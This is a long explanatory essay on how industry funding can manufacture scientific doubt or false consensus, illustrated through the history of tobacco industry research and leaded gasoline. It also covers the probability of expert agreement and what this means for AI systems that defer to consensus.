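# Manufactured Consensus and Manufactured Doubt by Industry-Funded Science

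## What expert agreement is evidence of, and how money can distort it

Industry-funded science is research, review and expert advice that a company or trade body pays for. Much of it is ordinary work. Drug makers, for example, pay for many of the trials that regulators rely on. It becomes a problem when the payer has a stake in the answer and some control over the result. Tobacco companies, makers of leaded gasoline, the sugar industry and opioid manufacturers all paid for science in ways that misled outsiders about what experts knew.

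A *conflict of interest* is a financial or other stake that could bias a researcher's or an organisation's judgement. A chemist who owns shares in a pesticide company has one even if she reports every measurement honestly. *Manufactured doubt* is the appearance of scientific disagreement, created by an interested party, on a question that the evidence largely answers. *Distract, delay, disrupt* (2019), a review of such efforts, examines five cases, including tobacco, coal dust and black lung, and the herbicide atrazine, and notes that the people with most reason to care often do not know the tactics. *Manufactured consensus* is the appearance of professional agreement, created by an interested party, on a claim that the evidence does not support.

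Manufactured doubt and manufactured consensus need opposite corrections. A reader facing manufactured doubt should move towards the majority of experts and give the dissenters less weight, while a reader facing manufactured consensus should do the reverse. General advice such as "trust the experts" or "be sceptical of experts" therefore corrects one distortion and worsens the other. The two can also look much alike from outside, with a large group on one side, a few critics on the other and industry money somewhere in the picture. To tell them apart, the reader has to find out which side the industry funds and how much of that side's support would remain without the money.

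### Why agreement counts as evidence

Most people cannot check for themselves whether a low dose of lead harms a child, so they defer to experts who can. The case for deferring is that when many experts work on a question separately and reach the same answer, their agreement is evidence that the answer is true. If it were false, they would all have had to make the same mistake independently, which becomes less probable with each additional expert.

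The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) traces the mathematical version to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose that judges vote on a yes-or-no question and that each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. With three judges, the chance that all are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single judge. The second column of the table extends this calculation.

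| Number of judges | Majority right, separate errors | Majority right, one shared review | Majority right, all copy one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% | 60% |
| 25 | 85% | 74% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% | 60% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 75% | 60% |

In the last column, every judge repeats a single source that is right 60% of the time, so a thousand judges are no more reliable than one. The third column is closer to real life, because the judges think for themselves but have all read the same review of the evidence. Three times in four the review is sound, and each judge is right 70% of the time. When it misleads, each is right only 30% of the time. Every judge still averages 60%, but the majority is never right more than 75% of the time, because adding judges does not correct a misleading review. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy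 says the group "cannot beat the facts" in front of it. A thousand judges who have read that review do about as well as eleven independent judges.

Two researchers who have never met or read each other's work can still make the same error if they use the same data, method or starting hypothesis, and a secret ballot does not prevent this.

A *likelihood ratio* expresses the same point. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and it measures how far the evidence should move belief. If a judge is right 60% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, a "yes" from that judge has a ratio of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. If ten judges independently vote yes, their ratios multiply to about 58, but if they all copied a single judge, the combined ratio is still 1.5.

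All this assumes that a review misleads only by chance, and less than half the time. A company that pays for the review may be trying to make it mislead more often than not on one particular question. If the review misleads three times in four, a single judge is right 40% of the time and a panel of 101 only 25%. Adding experts then makes the verdict less likely to be right, even though a larger panel makes it look more secure.

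### Where money can enter

Suppose, as an invented example, that a company pays for research related to the claim that its sweetener does not raise blood pressure. Its first opportunity to distort the evidence is in choosing which questions to study. It can fund good studies of salt, stress and heredity as causes of high blood pressure. Every finding may be correct, but the literature on those other causes grows while the literature on the sweetener does not.

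Study design gives sponsors more ways to get the result they want. A trial of a sweetener can run for four weeks instead of four years, or enrol only a few dozen healthy students. Suppose the trial is so small that it would detect a real effect only 30% of the time. If the sweetener is harmful, 70% of such trials will still report no effect, without anyone falsifying anything. If it is harmless, 95% will report no effect, given the usual 5% rate of false alarms. The likelihood ratio is less than 1.4, so a finding of "no effect" is very weak evidence that the sweetener is safe, though a press release can make it sound conclusive.

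At publication, the company can choose not to publish a trial with unwelcome results. It can also use *ghostwriting*, in which a company's writer drafts a paper, academics publish it under their own names, and the writer's role stays hidden. *Spin* is wording that makes a study's results look more favourable than the data justify. *Selective sharing* means publicising only the genuine findings that suit one side, which can mislead even a reader who knows that each finding is true. To look for the combined result of such choices, researchers measure the *funding effect*, the tendency of sponsored studies to reach conclusions that favour the sponsor more often than other studies do.

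A *review article* summarises existing studies instead of reporting new data. Its author decides which studies to include and how much weight to give each. A doctor who won't read forty trials may well read one review, which makes the review the shared source in the table. It is probably also a cheap place for a funder to intervene, since a review needs no laboratory or patients.

A professional society or health agency then turns reviews into a guideline. Some members of its panel may have conflicts of interest, but even a panel without any can go wrong if it relies on a bad review. Doctors sensibly follow the guideline because they cannot redo the work, and their practice comes to look like thousands of separate judgements in the guideline's favour.

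The last stage is public reputation, where textbooks, news reports and encyclopedias state that experts consider the sweetener safe. By then the sponsor is hard to identify, because a reference lists authors, title, journal and year but not who paid. To find out who funded the research, a reader has to trace the claim from encyclopedia to guideline to review to trial, and the trial report may not have disclosed it.

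Doubt probably takes less to manufacture than consensus. A few contrary studies and willing spokesmen may be enough to keep a question looking open, whereas a false consensus has to survive reviews and guidelines.

### When agreement indicates knowledge

Boaz Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) argues that outsiders with no other way to check a claim may infer from researchers' agreement that it is true when knowledge is the best explanation of that agreement. The other possible explanations are luck, a shared bias or misleading body of evidence, and agreement for reasons unrelated to truth. Miller's example of the last is a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation. The geneticists who drafted it disagreed about safe doses and hid the fact, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject.

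The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed, roughly, that the experts must be independent of one another, because followers who blindly repeat a guru add nothing to the guru's word. Miller finds this too strict, since scientists argue with each other and divide up the work, and their conclusions are usually better for it. Aviezer Tucker asked instead for a large, uncoerced group in which no subgroup shares some other trait that could explain its agreement. Miriam Solomon objected that different biases can happen to favor the same conclusion.

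Miller uses stomach ulcers as an example. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused ulcers, when the cause was a bacterium. A prominent scientist had seemed to refute the bacterial theory in 1954, and physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies sold antacids that patients took continuously, and had little to gain from a cure that took one course of antibiotics. The importance of this commercial interest is open to dispute. Paul Thagard explains the delay without it, arguing that the bacterial theory was not a coherent explanation until the 1980s.

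Miller ends up with three conditions, each a matter of degree:

- **Social calibration.** The experts use the same standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms, so that they agree on something definite and not just on a vague form of words.
- **Apparent consilience of evidence.** Varied lines of evidence, such as animal experiments and studies of human populations, all seem to point the same way, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing results that do not.
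- **Social diversity.** The people who agree differ in background, employer and financial ties.

The diversity condition bears most directly on funding, and Miller defends it with a hypothetical consensus that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. In this scenario, population studies find no link, chemical studies suggest that smoke loses some of its potency in open air, and the studies share no obvious flaw. Then it emerges that tobacco companies funded them all, directly or indirectly. The results are the same, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement. For it to be the best explanation again, the consensus would have to include publicly funded researchers, people without ties to the industry, and non-smokers as well as smokers. Miller compares this diversity to randomisation in a clinical trial, which guards against unforeseen influences as well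 as expected ones.

Miller qualifies the test in two ways. An agreement that fails it may still be correct, but the agreement adds nothing to what the evidence shows by itself. A consensus also doesn't have to be unanimous. If each of 100 experts independently has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, all 100 will accept it less than 1% of the time, but at least 90 will accept it about 99% of the time. Requiring unanimity would also let anyone who can find and fund one dissenter block a consensus.

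The consilience condition seems the hardest for an outsider to apply, because they can see the studies that agree but not the trials that a company never published.

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, puts more trust in consensus than Miller does. In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), she attributes the reliability of science to the way communities vet claims, and treats consensus as a crucial sign that a matter is settled, according to Harvard University's page on the book. Consensus is one of five elements in her account, along with diversity, method, evidence and values, she told the Harvard Gazette in *Defending Science in a Post-fact Era*. A review in Technology and Society describes trust in her account as a matter of degree, which falls as a community departs from her ideal of open and diverse criticism.

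In *Why Should We Trust Science?*, Oreskes points to the National Academy of Sciences, which picks review panels with a range of viewpoints. Scholars call this practice the "balancing of bias". It works if the members' biases point in different directions. If every member of a panel consulted for a drug's maker, their biases about the drug's safety would not balance, even if the members came from ten countries.

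### What this means for an AI that defers

A *language model*, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Many chatbots also use *retrieval*, which means they fetch documents in response to a question and base the answer on them. Their developers need some rule for which views to present. One candidate is *deference to consensus*, under which an AI should treat what the relevant experts agree on as correct, or as reasonable. Where experts differ, the AI would present the views they hold and leave out the rest.

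*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes an "Overton-pluralistic" model, which gives all the reasonable answers to a question and no unreasonable ones. The paper counts an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if large parts of the population agree with it. It mentions using expert annotators as one way to separate reasonable answers from unreasonable ones, and warns that drawing this line badly can produce false balance.

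AI developers' own rules also make answers depend partly on consensus. In a since-revised version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its assistant to give views attention in proportion to how widely they are accepted and how well the evidence supports them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to try to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Under either rule, a false impression of what experts accept can change the model's answer.

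*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two scores for checking a language model against a reference set of views that people support or regard as defensible. Coverage is the share of the reference set that the model presents, and validity is the share of the model's views that belong to the set. If experts supply the set, industry funding can corrupt it by adding a view that doesn't belong (manufactured doubt) or removing one that does (manufactured consensus). A model that reproduces the corrupted set exactly will still score perfectly on both measures.

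## How tobacco companies manufactured doubt

For about half a century, American tobacco companies promoted the view that nobody yet knew whether smoking caused lung cancer. Historians can follow the campaign closely because the companies' own files became public. In May 1994, an anonymous source known as "Mr. Butts" sent 4,000 pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). *The Cigarette Papers*, published by University of California Press, contains long extracts from them. Lawsuits forced the companies to release far more, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million tobacco company documents.

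Allan Brandt, a Harvard historian of medicine, testified for the US government in its lawsuit against the tobacco companies, drawing on company files and the papers of the industry's public relations firm. His testimony, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D*, is one side's evidence, but it quotes the documents at length, and the judge largely agreed with the government about what they showed.

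### A research committee instead of a denial

By the end of 1953, researchers had published at least five population studies linking smoking to lung cancer. In 1950, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham reported on 684 American patients, and Richard Doll and A. Bradford Hill reported on about 650 British patients. Both studies compared the patients' smoking with that of people without the disease. Doll and Hill also kept the diagnoses from their interviewers, so that the interviewers could not press the cancer patients harder about cigarettes. In December 1953, Wynder's team reported that more than half of the mice they had painted with cigarette tar developed tumours. Joseph Garland, the editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, had already called the link "proof within the everyday meaning of the word".

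On 14 December 1953, Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, gathered the heads of other tobacco companies at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They had not met as a group since a price-fixing conviction in 1939. Liggett was the only major company that stayed away. Executives from the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton also attended. The tobacco executives had in mind a "Tobacco Industry Committee for Public Information". John Hill, who ran the public relations firm, thought that just calling the harm unproven would look self-interested, and he advised the companies to sponsor research. Two weeks later they approved a Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

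Hill and Knowlton told its clients that they had "only one problem – confidence, and how to establish it". Timothy Hartnett, the president of Brown & Williamson, listed "how to handle significantly negative research results" among the difficulties ahead. His remark means that the executives were planning the publicity before the committee had awarded any grants. It doesn't prove bad faith, since any company might dread such results.

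In January 1954 the committee published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", written by Hill and Knowlton's executives, in 448 newspapers in 258 cities. The companies declared that there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised money for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". This promise gave smokers a reason to wait. It set no end date for the research, and the question could look open as long as the research continued.

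### What the committee produced

Many researchers had urged the companies to give the money to the National Research Council, the American Cancer Society or the National Cancer Institute, because the public would believe only an independent body, but the companies kept control. Hartnett, by then retired from Brown & Williamson, became the committee's first chairman. Its executive director, W. T. Hoyt, came from Hill and Knowlton and had no scientific background, and industry lawyers oversaw the work. The committee also hired its associate scientific director from the sugar industry's research foundation, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

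The scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a more distinguished figure, a biologist who had been president of the University of Michigan and had founded a well-known research laboratory. He called himself "an ultraconservative about cause and effect relationships" and favoured the "constitutional hypothesis", the idea that some inborn trait disposes people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Because he already held these views, the companies had little need to tell him what to say.

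They found other sceptics the same way. R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, thought heredity might explain the link. Joseph Berkson, who headed the Mayo Clinic's statistics unit, worried about how researchers had picked their patients and found it suspicious that smoking seemed to cause so many diseases. Brandt accepts that both raised real questions at first. The industry publicised their doubts long after other scientists had answered them, and eventually hired both men as consultants.

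The committee gave journalists scientists to quote. In November 1959 the US Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, published an article naming smoking as the principal cause of the rise in lung cancer. Hill and Knowlton had learned its contents in advance and promptly gave reporters a statement from Little, who dismissed the article as a rehash of old statistical studies. Newspapers printed the two together, so readers saw an eminent biologist disagreeing with the Surgeon General and had no way to tell that far more scientists agreed with Burney.

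The committee sent the same message directly to doctors and dentists in a periodical, *Tobacco and Health*, whose circulation eventually passed 500,000. Hoyt wrote in 1955 that the aim was a situation in which "the public will look to the TIRC for answers rather than to others".

Such work was hard to reconcile with the committee's claim to be objective, and its scientific advisers objected to joining public fights. So in 1958 the companies set up the Tobacco Institute as a separate body for lobbying and publicity. One of the institute's lawyers said this kept Little "inviolate and untainted in his ivory tower". The lawyers also saw him as a possible trial witness, and did not want him making public statements that an opponent could quote against him.

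### True findings as a distraction

The committee spent most of its money on research into other causes of cancer, which was much harder to object to than bad studies of smoking would have been. Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science*, a guide from researchers at the University of Bath, gives hormones and nutrition as examples, and Brandt adds genetics and environmental hazards. Three British tobacco industry scientists who toured American laboratories in 1958 reported that the committee's advisers were supporting, "almost without exception", projects with no direct relation to smoking and lung cancer.

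A scientist could do this work honestly and well. Suppose one proves that a certain factory dust causes lung cancer. That finding is about as probable whether or not smoking causes lung cancer, so its likelihood ratio on the smoking question is close to 1, and it should leave a reader's belief about cigarettes unchanged. The same is true of twenty more such findings. However, people tend to treat causes as alternatives, so a long list of other possible causes can make any one of them seem less likely. Little made use of this when he said that "literally hundreds of studies" had pointed to multiple factors in lung cancer. The number of studies reflected how much research existed on those factors and was not evidence about whether smoking was safe.

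Another cause of lung cancer can weaken the case against smoking only if it is more common among smokers. Dirty city air might help explain why lung cancer rose over fifty years, but not why smokers got it so much more often than non-smokers who breathed the same air. An inherited trait that predisposed people to both smoking and lung cancer could in principle explain that difference, so the constitutional hypothesis was the more serious alternative.

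Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, and five colleagues answered the genetic argument in 1959. If smoking were harmless and smokers got lung cancer nine times as often only because of a gene, that gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If one non-smoker in ten had it, at least nine smokers in ten would need it. Cornfield's group noted that nobody had found or even suggested a hidden factor so strongly linked to smoking. Doll and Hill also objected that heredity could not account for so steep a rise in lung cancer within a few decades.

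The industry still went on using both the constitutional hypothesis and the "multi-factorial" hypothesis, which blamed air pollution, viruses, food additives and hazards at work. In a 1972 memo, which SourceWatch transcribes from the later court opinion, Fred Panzer, a public relations man at the Tobacco Institute, described a proposal to persuade the public that these explanations were "at least as probable" as smoking. Ten years earlier, Alan Rodgman, a chemist at the cigarette maker R. J. Reynolds, had pointed out the weakness of the multi-factorial argument to his employer. He wrote that anyone who blamed air pollution had to accept the same kind of data that the industry rejected when it concerned cigarettes.

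Distraction research gave the companies a literature to cite, a steady supply of reasons for further study, and goodwill. Tobacco in Australia, a public health reference work, points out that scientists who depend on tobacco money may feel constrained in what they say about smoking. Because the individual findings were often true, checking them one at a time would not have exposed the method. Researchers have since built formal models of how such selection misleads even people who reason well.

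Tobacco funding did not always keep scientists loyal to the industry. Australia's tobacco companies set up a similar foundation in 1970, and in 1988 its entire scientific advisory committee wrote to the Medical Journal of Australia to say that smoking causes disease. The foundation closed six years later.

### Lawyers and the "doubt" memo

The research committee later renamed itself the Council for Tobacco Research. Besides its ordinary grants, it ran "special projects", for which the industry's lawyers helped choose the research. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) was an early study of the practice, based on the leaked Brown & Williamson papers and other company files.

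Federal judge Gladys Kessler later devoted a long section of her ruling, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), to the arrangement. In her introduction, which the campaign group Clear The Air reprinted in *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), she wrote that lawyers told scientists what research they should and should not do, and vetted papers before publication. According to Kessler, the lawyers also found "friendly" scientific witnesses, supported them with grants and large fees, and often hid the connection.

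Special projects thus supplied experts whom a company could put in front of a jury, which ordinary grants did not. A lawyer choosing projects for that purpose has good reason to prefer a study that will help a defendant over one that will settle a question. The lawyers' involvement was also useful because communications between lawyer and client are usually confidential. Kessler found that the companies had made baseless claims of attorney-client privilege to keep documents from coming out.

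The best-known document in the archive is a 1969 Brown & Williamson memo containing the sentence "Doubt is our product". SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* describes it as a plan for cigarette advertisements with text defending smoking. The memo's author, whose identity is uncertain, called doubt the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and a means of "establishing a controversy".

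The memo was about advertising to the general public, though people often quote it as a confession about research. Its writer also hoped to "put across the real facts about smoking and health", and so may have thought that the case against cigarettes was weak. Panzer's memo is better evidence of the industry's overall strategy. Writing privately to the Tobacco Institute's president, he said that for nearly twenty years the industry had relied on "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

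### What the companies knew

The table compares public statements with what industry scientists wrote at about the same time. All the examples come from documents in Brandt's testimony.

| Date | In public | Inside the industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–54 | The Frank Statement: there is no proof that cigarettes cause lung cancer | Claude Teague of R. J. Reynolds, February 1953: clinical data "tend to confirm" a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer |
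| 1956–59 | Little: tobacco tar contains no known carcinogens | Rodgman isolates benzpyrene, a potent carcinogen, from the smoke of Camels, and later reports eight compounds that cause cancer in mice |
| 1958 | Hartnett repeats that the companies' products are "not injurious to health" | The three British visitors: all but one of the experts they met believe that smoking causes lung cancer |
| 1962 | Little, on a British medical report: it contains no new evidence | Rodgman: the evidence against cigarettes is "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant" |

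Teague and Rodgman were staff scientists. Their reports establish that the information was available inside the firms, but do not prove that company presidents agreed with their conclusions. In 1962 Rodgman asked his employer how it could plead "not proven" in public while withholding data about its own cigarette smoke for fear of commercial damage.

The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under civil racketeering law. After a nine-month trial with 84 witnesses, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking and had known many of the facts for fifty years or more. She ordered them to publish corrective statements and to stop calling cigarettes "light" or "low tar". In 2009, three appeal judges unanimously upheld her finding of liability and almost all of her remedies, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free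 Kids.

Brandt dates the scientific consensus to the mid-1950s, but Kessler found that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 and that no consensus existed until the end of that period. If Kessler is right, an independent scientist could still hold in 1954 that there was no proof, and the Frank Statement exaggerated a real uncertainty.

That defence is harder to accept after 1957, when a study group organised by the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and two national health institutes judged the evidence to be "beyond reasonable doubt". Even if the consensus formed when Kessler says it did, the companies repeated the same message for decades afterwards.

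### The campaign on second-hand smoke

From the 1970s the industry faced a new question about whether smoke harms the people around a smoker. The European Environment Agency observes that it responded with much the same methods it had used in the 1950s. The threat to sales was arguably greater, because a danger to bystanders justifies banning smoking in offices and restaurants.

In the late 1980s the tobacco companies created the Center for Indoor Air Research. It funded work on other problems with indoor air, such as dirty filters, just as the earlier committee had funded work on other causes of cancer. In Australia, a consultancy called Healthy Buildings International presented itself as independent and argued that better ventilation would deal with tobacco smoke. It won a seat on the committee revising the national standards for indoor air, and kept it until its links to the industry became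 public in 2002.

Philip Morris meanwhile ran a secret plan, the Whitecoat Project, to pay apparently independent scientists who would help to "resist and roll back smoking restrictions". Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies* also describes a 1990s front group, The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which attacked research on second-hand smoke as "junk science" and praised work that suited the industry as "sound science". The earlier committee had asked for more research in the 1950s, but the coalition asked for stricter standards of proof, which could disqualify existing research.

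These efforts influenced the scientific literature. Barnes and Bero (1998) found that reviews by authors with industry ties overwhelmingly judged second-hand smoke harmless. Philip Morris also had a strategy it called "sand in the gears". Landman and Glantz (2009) report that the resulting political and administrative obstacles delayed a US Environmental Protection Agency assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992.

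### How far it worked

The campaign failed to persuade experts who examined the evidence for themselves. Britain's Royal College of Physicians concluded in 1962 that smoking was an important cause of lung cancer. The US Surgeon General's advisory committee reached the same conclusion for men in January 1964, and found that the more limited data for women pointed the same way.

The American committee was designed to produce an agreement that nobody could dismiss. The Surgeon General, Luther Terry, started with about 150 names and left out anyone who had already taken a public position. Several medical bodies and the Tobacco Institute could each strike off any name without giving a reason. Three of the ten members he appointed smoked cigarettes. Few panels could come closer to meeting Miller's condition of social diversity.

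The members drew on a literature of some 7,000 articles and set out five tests for a cause:

- whether different studies agree;
- how strong the association is;
- how specific it is to the disease;
- whether exposure comes before the illness;
- whether the whole picture fits what biologists know.

They found that average smokers had nine to ten times a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer, and heavy smokers at least twenty times. Ten years of industry-funded research made little difference to this result, probably because so little of it was about smoking. According to Brandt, the sceptics and their sponsors had produced no new research that challenged the main finding.

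Brandt describes widespread public confusion about the risks in 1964, though it is difficult to say how much of it the industry caused, because smokers had their own reasons to hope that the scientists were wrong. Policy was also slow to change, and the industry's denials on some questions continued for another generation. In 1994 Brown & Williamson's chief executive told Congress that nicotine was not addictive, although industry documents show that companies had known since the 1960s that it was. Tobacco companies also sold "low tar" cigarettes from the early 1970s. A former research director at Philip Morris testified that the company's unpublished studies had found no health benefit from them, because smokers compensated by changing how they smoked.

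Manufactured doubt was only one cause of the delay in regulation. Tobacco firms appear to have known that their voluntary agreements on marketing and warning labels did not work, judging by a 1989 planning document written for a major British company and cited in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025). They promoted the agreements anyway, to prevent binding laws and stay on good terms with governments. A government can accept the science and still settle for a weak agreement, so the slow pace of regulation does not show how many people the research programme fooled.

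The companies eventually found that doubt could hurt them in court, because smokers who had believed their reassurances had a better claim for damages. Their lawyers came to argue that everyone had always known smoking was dangerous. Robert Proctor, a historian at Stanford, described this as rewriting history in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007).

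### What tobacco companies fund now

A 1998 settlement dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research, and Kessler's ruling barred the American companies from recreating them (Matthes, Fabbri, Dance and colleagues, 2023, *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*).

Much of the companies' research now concerns products meant to replace cigarettes, such as e-cigarettes and devices that heat tobacco without burning it. Philip Morris International and British American Tobacco each claim to employ more than 400 scientists and other specialists. In their own studies, the companies consistently conclude that heated tobacco is much less harmful than smoking. They may be right, and a company that develops a new product has to test it.

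Hardly anyone outside the tobacco industry has run trials of heated tobacco. According to Tobacco Tactics, a 2022 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that tobacco companies had funded every randomised trial of these products. A University of Bath review of 40 clinical trials, published the same year, found industry ties in 29 and concluded that the trials as a group were too weak to guide policy. Both counts are four years old, and independent trials may have appeared since.

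Companies have also kept paying for research through other organisations. In 2017 Philip Morris International set up the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World with a grant, and the company remained its only funder for years. Some of the foundation's grant holders did not declare the connection when they published. Tobacco Tactics reports that research funded by the foundation blamed public health bodies and the media for the slowing decline in smoking. The e-cigarette maker JUUL sponsored a whole issue of the American Journal of Health Behavior to present its own studies, according to Truth Initiative's *How the tobacco industry is renewing its assault on science*.

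Several leading journals, including the *BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, refuse tobacco-funded papers. The policy denies the companies some prestige, but they can still post the same work on preprint servers, which do not require peer review, or send it to a journal that accepts tobacco funding. *Tobacco in Australia* cites a 2017 review of tobacco papers that one such journal, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, had published. Of the papers with industry-affiliated authors, 76% reached conclusions favourable to the industry, and none reached an unfavourable one.

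## How one industry-funded laboratory came to define safe lead exposure

Tobacco companies had to manufacture doubt because scientists they did not pay kept publishing evidence against cigarettes. The makers of leaded gasoline faced far fewer such scientists. From the mid-1920s until the 1960s, industry paid for nearly all American research on what lead does to the body, and most of the results came from one laboratory in Cincinnati.

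When one sponsor has a *research monopoly* of this kind, experts can agree without anyone silencing dissenters, because hardly anyone else has data to challenge the sponsor's findings. Anyone who surveyed doctors in 1960, or an AI trained on what they had written, would have found broad agreement that lead in the air was harmless. *The Removal of Lead from Gasoline* (Needleman, 2000) calls this the prevailing consensus from 1926 to 1965. The doctors' agreement added little evidence beyond the laboratory's own claims, however many of them shared it.

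### The deaths of 1924

Engine knock is a rattle caused by fuel igniting at the wrong moment, and it limits the engine's power. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon of gasoline stopped knock for about a penny a gallon. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) uses company memos to show that they also knew ethyl alcohol and benzene worked, although executives later told the government that lead had no substitute. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell the additive. DuPont, which owned part of General Motors, helped make it.

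Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923 without any safety research. In October 1922, a chemist had warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health." *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reports that one of the service's directors opposed running experiments, which might take a year, and suggested relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked, Thomas Midgley, who led the General Motors research, admitted that the industry had no data.

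General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust fumes. The first agreement, in September 1923, left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 the company had won the right to see manuscripts for "comment and criticism". Two months later Ethyl asked for "approval" as well, and the bureau agreed, which gave Ethyl a veto over the bureau's findings about its product.

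In the last week of October 1924, five of the 49 workers in one unit at Standard Oil's plant in Elizabeth, New Jersey, died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. Men had also died at plants in Dayton and southern New Jersey. Historians' counts differ, but Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, puts the known deaths at 13 to 15. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded gasoline.

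The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that its test animals were unharmed and that a dangerous build-up of lead in the streets seemed unlikely. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on lead poisoning, objected that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and let no dust collect. Emery Hayhurst, a respected state health official who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, defended the bureau in an editorial in the American Journal of Public Health, using the phrase "complete safety". Because the editorial was unsigned, readers mistook his opinion for the view of their profession.

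### The conference and the committee

The Surgeon General called industry, labour and public health experts to Washington on 20 May 1925. Everybody agreed that the factory deaths had to stop, and Ethyl promised to stop them. The deaths were little evidence of the risk to drivers and pedestrians, since the workers had handled the concentrated compound. Hamilton pointed out that a company could control conditions in a factory but not across a country. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned that poisoning from exhaust would develop so gradually that nearly every car would use the fuel before anyone noticed.

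Robert Kehoe, a young physician at the University of Cincinnati whom General Motors had hired the year before, replied on the industry's behalf. He said the companies would stop selling leaded gasoline at once if anyone could show an actual hazard, but that nobody should throw away so useful a product "on the basis of opinion". Alan Loeb later named this the Kehoe rule and observed that Ethyl gained from it whether or not the fuel was harmful. If the fuel was harmless, the company had been right, and if it was harmful, the public would bear the damage during the years it took to prove it.

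The critics wanted the companies to prove safety first. They had little evidence of their own, and most of the health professionals present thought a ban would be unfair without proof of danger. The lead industry later replied, correctly, that nobody can prove any substance absolutely safe. The critics won on the more practical issue of who would do the research. The conference asked for a committee of seven experts and an investigation paid for entirely with public money, and Ethyl suspended sales until the committee reported.

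The committee had about seven months. It compared 134 drivers and garage workers who used leaded gasoline with 57 who did not, and with 61 men who worked in factories full of lead dust. In January 1926 it found "no good grounds" for banning leaded gasoline, provided that its distribution and use were regulated. The members knew that a short study of grown men could settle little. They warned that longer exposure might cause less obvious chronic disease, and urged Congress to pay for further research under the Surgeon General.

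Part of their reassurance came from an Ethyl test suggesting that 70% of the lead stayed in the engine. One member used that figure to estimate that people would breathe air with about 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. When government scientists sampled the air of three cities in the early 1960s, they found at least 1.4 micrograms, 70 times as much. Traffic had grown enormously by then, which explains part of the gap.

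Congress never funded the follow-up studies. Kehoe wrote that since there was no sign of immediate danger, further studies should go ahead "at the expense of the industry most concerned". Newspapers reported that leaded gasoline had been found safe, though the committee's finding was only provisional, and sales resumed in 1926. The manufacturers paid the people who would now check that finding.

### The only source of new information

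Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, opened a laboratory on the University of Cincinnati's medical campus with money from Ethyl, DuPont and others, and made Kehoe its director. Kehoe was also a professor and Ethyl's medical director. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) reports that the university paid him a dollar a year and the lead industry paid the rest of his salary. He became president of both the American Academy of Occupational Medicine and the American Industrial Hygiene Association, so he helped lead the professions that might have checked his work.

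In a letter to the university's president, Kehoe called the Kettering Laboratory "the only source of new information on this subject" and said that it influenced health officials in America and abroad.

Other researchers occasionally produced results that the lead industry did not welcome. In 1943 Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had had lead poisoning. Kovarik writes that lead industry officials offered Byers research money and threatened to sue when he refused it, and that the work did not continue. Foreign governments drew on a wider literature. *Round and Round It Goes* reports that by 1934 nine countries had restricted lead paint based on published case reports.

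### Kehoe's argument and its weak points

Kehoe's defence of leaded gasoline had four parts, and he had experiments to support the first three.

Kehoe concluded that lead in the body was natural and that people had always carried it. He had found lead even in Dayton factory workers who did not handle tetraethyl lead. When critics said that the whole factory was contaminated, he went to a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead there as well.

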